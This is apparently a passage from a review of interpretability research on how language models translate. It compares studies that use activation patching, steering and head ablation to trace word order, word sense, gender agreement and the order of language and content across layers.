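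They then kept only the 12 heads that ranked in the top 100 for all four directions and divided the vector among them. This raised the score by 77% for English to German and 25% for English to Chinese, but left German to English almost unchanged and still lowered Chinese to English by 14%. Lasnier and colleagues say this work reduced language errors without improving translation, which is too harsh a summary of the refined version.

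They may still be right about the cause. A 77% increase takes the English-to-German score from 12.6 to about 22.3, close to the 21.9 that the unmodified model scored on its error-free answers. The vector could have produced this increase just by getting the model to answer in German, without improving its German translations.

It seems odd that heads chosen with mismatched answers correct the output language, since that kind of corruption leaves the target language intact. This may be because many wrong-language answers are failures to translate, like Wang and colleagues' example of an English-to-Chinese answer that is still in English. A vector that makes the model translate would correct such an answer just as well as one that makes it write Chinese.

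### Is the first token enough?

Lasnier and colleagues also repeated their search in Gemma 3 4B using the first token of the answer, the third token or a random one, instead of choosing the token by divergence. All the choices gave similar top heads for both language and translation, and the first token gave the same two top language heads as their original method. In Gemma 3 12B, steering worked about equally well whichever position they had used to find the heads, but the choice mattered more in smaller models.

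They conclude that testing the first token is enough to find the important heads for sentence translation. This is encouraging for word-level research, because it means a one-token measurement can detect heads active throughout a sentence.

But the conclusion probably holds only for the kind of head this method can find. "Answer in French" and "keep the meaning" apply to every token of a translation, so it makes sense that the position hardly matters. The relevant source word, however, changes from one token to the next. A head that supplies "car" would help at "voiture" but not at "J'", and averaging its output over different sentences would remove "car".

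### Heads that follow the source sentence

Liu and colleagues looked for heads that do keep track of individual words. Their token alignment heads attend to the source token that corresponds to the token the model is writing, for example to "car" when it writes "voiture". *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), which uses the same method, describes their Translation Score as the share of aligned tokens for which a head's strongest attention falls on the right source token:

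$$\text{TS}_h = \frac{\text{tokens where head } h \text{ attends most to the right source token}}{\text{tokens with a known source token}}$$

If a translation has ten tokens with a known counterpart in the source sentence and a head attends most strongly to the right counterpart for six of them, the head scores 0.6. A larger language model identifies the counterparts by matching up the words in the two sentences.

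Liu and colleagues found such heads in every model they studied. They made up a small share of all heads and were largely the same across language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation performance and harmed other multilingual tasks less, though the effect on those tasks varied. Removing other heads at random did little harm to translation. During training, the number of these heads rose quickly, levelled off and then declined.

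An earlier paper, *Salute the Classic* (2024), missed this kind of alignment because it averaged attention across all 32 layers of a Llama 2 model trained for translation. When the model translated "Heute gehe ich in den Park" into English, every English token seemed to attend mainly to the same German word, "in". Such an average can easily hide a few heads that attend to the right words.

*AlignAtt4LLM* uses the heads in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. For each language pair, it selects the eight heads with the highest Translation Scores in a Gemma model and uses their attention to decide whether to commit to the next part of the translation. In a diagnostic test, even these heads put only 17% of their attention on source tokens and 81% on other parts of the prompt. The evidence that token alignment heads matter therefore comes from removing them rather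 than from their scores.

When Lasnier and colleagues checked Qwen3 1.7B, they found none of Liu and colleagues' heads among their own. They attribute this to the different aims of the two methods. A more specific cause may be that they patch in averages, which can't carry a particular word. Feucht and colleagues instead patched in concept heads' outputs from a specific prompt, which let them transfer the meaning "child" from one translation to another. So a search for the components behind sentence translation needs both kinds of patching, with averages to find the heads that specify the task and outputs from specific prompts to find the heads that supply the words.

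The source heads that Zhang and colleagues describe seem to be the single-word counterpart of token alignment heads, since both attend to the word being translated. But Lasnier and colleagues compared their own heads with Liu and colleagues' only in Qwen3 1.7B, and with Zhang and colleagues' only in Llama 2 7B, so their comparisons don't show whether source heads and token alignment heads are the same. A prompt such as the flower line can't show this either, because it contains only one word to translate. A head that always attends to the most recent noun would attend to "flower" there, but in a sentence about a flower and a car it would often attend to the wrong noun.

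## What single-word prompts cannot show: word order, context and longer output

To translate "I saw the green car" into French, a model has to write "voiture" (car) before "verte" (green), reversing the English order. A single-word prompt can't show how a model does this, because there is nothing to reorder. It also can't show how a model uses context to choose between two senses of a word, makes words agree, recognises idioms or keeps track of its place in a sentence. Researchers have studied how models handle word order and gender agreement internally in some detail, but they have done little work on the rest.

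### Word order

The experiments in *Separating Syntax from Language* come closest to a step between words and sentences. They use short sentences from three datasets, each built around one difference in word order:

| Dataset | Sentences | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun phrase | 197 | adjective before or after the noun | "the heavy bag", French "le sac lourd" |
| clause | 154 | verb before or after the object | "the woman closes the window", Turkish "kadın pencereyi kapatır" (woman window closes) |
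| modal verb | 31 | modal before or after the main verb | "the teacher has to sleep", Turkish "öğretmen uyumak zorunda" (teacher sleep has-to) |

The researchers patched internal states between two prompts, much as Dumas and colleagues did with single words. Their prompts already contain the start of the answer, so the next word reveals the word order. In the main example, the donor prompt translates into Dutch and the recipient prompt into French. After one solved example, they end like this:

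```
English: "I saw the red chair" - Dutch: "Ik zag de
English: "I saw the green car" - Français: "J'ai vu la
```

Without a patch, the donor continues with "rode" (red) and the recipient with "voiture". The prompts differ in word order, language and content, so there are eight possible next words:

| Language and content | Noun first | Adjective first |
|---|---|---|
| French, green car | voiture | verte |
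| French, red chair | chaise | rouge |
| Dutch, green car | auto | groene |
| Dutch, red chair | stoel | rode |

In Llama 3 8B, as the patched layer gets later, the answer's word order changes first, then its language, then its content. Patching an early layer leaves the answer as "voiture" (French for "car"). From layer 14, the most probable word is "verte" (French for "green"), which still describes the green car but puts the adjective first, as Dutch does. From layer 17 it is "groene" (Dutch for "green"), and from layer 19 it is "rode" (Dutch for "red").

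The researchers repeated this with three models and many language pairs. For each combination of model and dataset, they recorded how much patching raised the probability of three kinds of word, and at which layer the rise was largest (in brackets):

| Dataset | Model | Donor's word order only ("verte") | Word order and language ("groene") | All three ("rode") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noun phrase | mGPT | 0.02 (7) | 0.12 (12) | 0.23 (19) |
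| noun phrase | Aya Expanse | 0.10 (11) | 0.52 (19) | 0.65 (31) |
| noun phrase | Llama 3 | 0.09 (14) | 0.21 (16) | 0.55 (25) |
| clause | mGPT | 0.00 (7) | 0.04 (12) | 0.09 (19) |
| clause | Aya Expanse | 0.07 (15) | 0.27 (16) | 0.41 (29) |
| clause | Llama 3 | 0.08 (14) | 0.11 (14) | 0.31 (27) |
| modal verb | mGPT | 0.00 (7) | 0.07 (12) | 0.35 (23) |
| modal verb | Aya Expanse | 0.06 (18) | 0.37 (19) | 0.63 (29) |
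| modal verb | Llama 3 | 0.05 (15) | 0.19 (16) | 0.57 (31) |

The layers follow the same order in eight of the nine combinations. The exception is Llama 3 on clauses, where word order and language peak at the same layer. The evidence is weaker than this count suggests, because in two of mGPT's three combinations the effect on word order rounds to zero, so its peak at layer 7 means little. In the other six that follow this order, the probability rises by at most 0.10.

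The results also differ by direction, which the averages don't show. With modal verbs, Aya Expanse and Llama 3 adopted the donor's word order to some extent when Turkish was the donor language (0.12 and 0.10), but not at all when it was the recipient language (0.00 in both). This counts against the simple explanation that patching just pushes the model towards English word order, because Turkish is the language in that dataset whose order differs from English. The noun-phrase dataset can't rule it out, because all its donor languages put the adjective first, as English does.

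The evidence that language changes before content is stronger than the evidence that word order is a stage of its own. On noun phrases, words like "groene", which combine the donor's language with the recipient's content, gained 0.52 in Aya Expanse and 0.21 in Llama 3. But in Aya Expanse's raw probabilities for French and Dutch, word order and language switched together at layer 15. The test also looks at only one word, so "verte" shows that the model is about to write an adjective, but not that it has planned the order of the whole phrase.

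They also tried 27 more natural sentences from Flores-200. Aya Expanse and mGPT again peaked in the expected order, while Llama 3 changed word order and language at the same layer. For mGPT, however, the largest change in the word-order column was −0.04, so patching never raised the probability. The researchers consider this sample too small for firm conclusions.

### A head that responds to word order

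Next, the researchers looked for attention heads behind the change, in layer 14 of Llama 3, layer 15 of Aya Expanse and layer 11 of mGPT. They patched one head at a time and compared its effect with the average for that layer:

$$R(h,t) = \frac{P(t \mid \text{head } h \text{ patched})}{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h' \in H} P(t \mid \text{head } h' \text{ patched})}$$

Here $t$ is a possible next word and $H$ is the set of heads in the layer. Suppose patching one head gives "verte" a probability of 0.01 on average, but patching head 25 gives it a probability of 0.04. The ratio for head 25 is then 4.

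One head stood out in Llama 3 (head 25) and one in Aya Expanse (head 0), with ratios of up to about 3 to 5. In mGPT, two heads shared the effect, with ratios of 1.44 and 1.27, and the stronger one also influenced the language. The ratio can be high while the probability is still low, as in the example with invented numbers, so these heads don't necessarily change the word order on their own.

To check that the heads respond to word order and not to language, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average output for a different target language. If the recipient's target is French, the Vietnamese average should change little, because Vietnamese also puts the noun first. The German average should make an adjective more likely, but not a German adjective. The results mostly followed this pattern. The effects were small, which the researchers attributed to changing only one head.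 They were weaker in Aya Expanse and disappeared in both larger models when the recipient's target was German.

The heads' average outputs were no more similar between languages with the same word order than between languages with different word orders. So a head can influence word order without a common vector for "noun first".

The researchers note that they tested only a few constructions, and that grammatical case or dependencies between distant words may work differently. Their sentences are also artificial, and the solved example in each prompt comes from the same dataset as the question. A model that has just processed a noun phrase with the same structure may determine the word order earlier than it would in ordinary text.

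### Choosing a sense from context

The English word "bat" is "chauve-souris" in French if it means the animal and "batte" if it means the thing used to hit a ball. A single-word test has to accept both. In "The bat flew out of the cave", only "chauve-souris" is right, but the clues come after "bat", so the model can't determine which meaning applies at that word's position. It has to combine "bat" with "flew" or "cave" at a later position. Dumas and colleagues patched the position of the word being translated, and in a sentence like this the same patch would miss the model's choice between the two meanings.

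Nobody seems to have traced this choice inside a language model while it translates. The nearest evidence comes from studies that don't involve translation. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. The internal states for different senses were most distinct in the middle layers and then became more similar, while the next-token predictions differed most in the final layers. Patching showed that the differences remaining in the late layers determined the output. A researcher who only measured the similarity of the late vectors could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had lost the distinction between senses.

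*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) reports a similar result for invented words with two unrelated meanings. When the sentence contained a clue to the intended meaning, models separated the two meanings in the middle layers. Without a clue, their internal states leaned towards the more frequent meaning. If translation works the same way, asking a model to translate "bat" without context mostly shows which sense is more common in the training text.

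In word-level translation, the concept also reaches the last position in the middle layers. A model might plausibly choose between a word's senses before or during that step, but testing this would require patching between sentences such as "The bat flew away" and "The bat broke in two" during translation.

### Agreement and inflection

An English noun like "cook" doesn't show gender, but its Italian translation usually needs a masculine or feminine article. In a sentence, a pronoun several words away may show which gender is meant. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,582 pairs of sentences that differ only in such a pronoun. In one pair, a cook makes soup for a housekeeper "because she helped clean the room", and the other sentence has "he" instead of "she". ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" as the feminine "la governante" both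 times.

Llama 2 7B, which many single-word experiments used, gave the right form for both sentences in only 13% to 20% of the pairs, depending on the target language. Manna and colleagues therefore studied the internals of three models further trained for translation: TowerInstruct 7B, GemmaX2 9B and TowerPlus 9B. They ranked the attention heads by how much they attended to the pronoun while the model wrote the article and noun. Then they switched off the top heads, up to 20 at a time, and compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles. They used only pairs that the model had translated correctly.

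| Model | Heads switched off | Feminine changed to masculine | Masculine changed to feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 to 6 | 74% to 79% | 4% to 10% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 to 17 | 50% to 52% | 5% to 8% |
| TowerPlus | 7 to 16 | 19% to 28% | about 1% |

The ranges cover Italian, French and Spanish. Switching off fewer than 3% of a model's heads caused these changes, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the models use the selected heads to connect the article with the pronoun. In the housekeeper example, the pronoun comes after the noun, so the heads carry a clue that the noun's position can't contain. A model translating "bat" would need a similar mechanism.

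Manna and colleagues suggest that the models write masculine forms by default unless the heads override this. When the pronoun was "they", the three models used the masculine in 69% to 93% of cases. Lasnier and colleagues proposed something similar for languages, with English as the default and language heads overriding it.

However, the heads could carry "he" just as well as they carry feminine clues. Without the heads, the model would still write the masculine because it's the default, so the difference between the two columns doesn't rule this out. Manna and colleagues also acknowledge that other heads may handle masculine clues, and that ranking heads by direct attention misses information that travels through intermediate positions.

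In languages such as Polish and Russian, a noun's ending also depends on its role in the sentence. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, included this kind of inflection in a study of four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They forced individual attention heads to put 99% of their weight on a chosen word, then checked whether the model more often ranked the correct translation as more probable than versions with one wrong word.

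Some attention heads improved the choice of gender in several target languages, and a few also helped with other problems that depend on context. The results for inflection weren't statistically significant. But the dataset doesn't mark which context words determine the ending, so Maka and colleagues could test only attention from the inflected word to the English phrase it translates. They could easily have missed heads that attend to a verb or preposition elsewhere in the sentence. How a model picks an ending during translation is therefore still largely unknown.

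Their experiments also show why attention alone isn't enough to identify important heads. In EuroLLM 1.7B, head 9 of layer 14 attended strongly to the English word being translated, but accuracy hardly changed when Maka and colleagues reduced that attention almost to zero, apparently because other heads could serve the same function. In contrast, training head 4 of layer 19 to attend more to the word that determines a German pronoun's gender raised accuracy on these pronouns by 2.7 percentage points, from 83.1%, and barely changed general translation quality.

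Some attention heads that matter for translation also matter for grammar outside it. In each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and an Aya model, Brinton and colleagues chose the ten heads with the most positive effect on translation and the ten with the most negative effect. They then used MultiBLiMP to test whether the model prefers a correct sentence to a near copy with an agreement error. Switching off the first ten heads weakened this preference in all eight target languages, and switching off the other ten strengthened it. So a head that looks specific to translation may partly be helping the model write grammatical text in the target language. Researchers are unlikely to notice this if they test only uninflected nouns.

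### Idioms

In French, "it's raining cats and dogs" can be "il pleut des cordes", literally "it's raining ropes". No word in the English sentence means "ropes", so the model has to process the phrase as a whole and produce a French phrase with the same meaning. Single-word prompts can't test this. Tools that match words across languages don't help much either. For example, the score used to identify token alignment heads counts only tokens with a known counterpart in the source sentence, and "cordes" has none.

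*Separating Syntax from Language* deliberately excludes idioms from its data. The researchers had ChatGPT pair nouns with adjectives and told it to avoid pairs whose meaning doesn't follow from the two words. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) and *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) study how language models process idioms internally, but there seems to be no comparable work on how models translate them.

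### Keeping its place

When a model translates "the red house" as "la maison rouge", it has to skip "red", translate "house", and then go back to "red". It therefore needs some record of which words it has already translated. A single-word prompt doesn't require this record because there is only one word to translate.

The token alignment heads that Liu and colleagues found follow the source sentence well enough to guide the live speech translation system in *AlignAtt4LLM*. The system drafts up to 16 tokens of translation at a time and stops before the first token for which the heads attend too far beyond the words received so far. In its faster setting, it scored 28.8 BLEU for German, compared with 22.4 for the competition organisers' baseline, but it scored below the baseline for Chinese. The two systems may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the heads contribute.

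Knowing where these heads attend doesn't explain what directs them back to "red", which is still untranslated, after the model writes "maison". The signal could come from the French words already written, or from a mark that the model keeps for each source word. A researcher could take the model's state from a point where it has already translated "red", patch it into a point where it hasn't, and see whether the model leaves the word out.

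### Language and content in whole sentences

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer study when a model determines the language and the content of a whole sentence by patching states from successful translations into failing ones. In one comparison, the model translates well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. They patch the last position of the prompt, the colon after the target language's name, one layer at a time and only while the model produces the first token. The model then writes the rest of the sentence without intervention.

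To separate the content of the sentence from a general signal such as "write English", they use four kinds of donor state:

| Donor state | Where it comes from | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| matched | a successful translation of the same sentence | can supply both content and language |
| shuffled | a successful translation of another sentence | same kind of state, wrong content |
| mean | the average over all successful translations, at normal length | no particular sentence's content |
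| mean difference | the average successful state minus the average failing one, added to the recipient's state | whether one general direction is enough |

Patching Gemma 3 4B at layer 16 from a donor prompt whose target language is English makes the model write in English, even if the donor comes from an unrelated sentence. Patching with the mean or the mean difference worked about as well, so one general direction is enough to switch the output to English. At the best layer for each patch, 68% to 94% of the outputs were in English.

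Content started to matter at layer 17. When both prompts had the same target language, so that the language couldn't change, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.8 points on chrF++, a measure of overlap in characters and words, and the shuffled donor made it 2.4 points worse. Most changes to a specific target language outside the group of English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script came later, at around layer 24. Two other models went through the same stages:

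| Model | Layers | English default | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

A gain of 1.8 points is small for a patch that supplies the content of the right sentence. Qian and Scherrer also tested multiple-choice reading questions with one-letter answers. Gemma's accuracy with the matched donor rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, but stayed at chance with the shuffled donor. When the answer is one letter, as with 花, everything the model needs has to reach the last position before it answers. In a sentence, most of the content can stay at the positions of the source words until the model needs it. Single-word tests therefore probably exaggerate how much of a translation passes through any one position.

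The third stage is the least certain. Patches from a Swedish prompt into a Nynorsk one changed the language of only 12% of the outputs, and patches from Russian into Ukrainian only 8%, compared with 44% for Khmer and Chinese. The patch may often fail because the original target language is still named in the prompt, and attention heads can attend to that name again after the first token. The logit lens results do support a late stage, since tokens in Cyrillic and Chinese script became much more probable at layer 24.

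The first two stages are also less distinct in Llama 3.1. Its shift to English built up over layers 10 to 13, and by layer 13 the matched donor already had a small but significant advantage.

### Do the stages contradict the single-word results?

Dumas and colleagues found that the target language reaches the last position before the concept, whereas Qian and Scherrer found that the final language comes after the content. These results may be compatible, because Dumas and colleagues' main single-word experiment used donor prompts that translated into Italian. In Gemma, Qian and Scherrer found that English and some other well-resourced languages in Latin script arrived early, and Italian would probably be among them. If so, both studies would put language before content for Italian.

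The distances between the stages are also consistent. The language and concept stages overlapped more in Llama 3 8B than in Llama 2 7B, and Qian and Scherrer found a gap of only one layer in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

"English default" may also be a misleading name for what the patches changed. The donor prompts in that test asked for English, so the switch at layer 16 could simply be where the requested language appears. The logit lens gives better evidence of a default, because it shows English function words in intermediate layers when the model is translating into Nynorsk.

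Other differences between the studies make their layers hard to compare. With single words, a mixed answer like "limone" directly shows what has arrived. Qian and Scherrer kept the content the same, so they had to infer its arrival from the quality of the translation. Their recipients are also translations the model does badly, where its own choice of language may be weak and easy to overwrite. For example, when the recipient's target was Kashmiri, all four donors switched the language at layer 17.

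Both of these studies patch the end of the prompt, just after the name of the target language, so the patched position isn't the main difference between them. The position matters more for *Separating Syntax from Language*, where the last token belongs to a partly written answer. Its donors include Russian and Chinese, and language still comes before content in its averages. But a token from a Russian sentence already reveals the language, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a label.

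Research on factual recall adds another apparent contradiction. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) patched states from English prompts such as "France's capital is" into prompts in other languages that asked for something else, such as the official language of France. In EuroLLM and XGLM, the model at first answered the English question in the language of the receiving prompt, for example with "París" in Spanish. The states therefore encoded the request before the language, and the answer after both.

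Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of their order, which is true only if "content" means the request. If it means the answer, language comes first in both studies. In the single-word experiment, the request is always to translate, so the patch can't show when the request arrives.

A direct test would reverse the languages in the single-word experiment. The donor prompt could be for translating "book" from French into Russian, and the recipient prompt for translating "lemon" from German into Italian. If the output language arrives before the content, patching the middle layers should produce "лимон", the Russian for "lemon". If the content arrives first when the output language is one like Russian, patching should produce "libro", the Italian for "book".

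Researchers would have to run this experiment on both single words and short sentences in one model, patch the same position each time, and include prompts that the model translates well. If "libro" appears in both cases, the order depends on the target language, and the studies agree. If single words produce "лимон" and sentences produce the donor's content in Italian, the order really changes with longer output, and single-word prompts are a poor guide to it.
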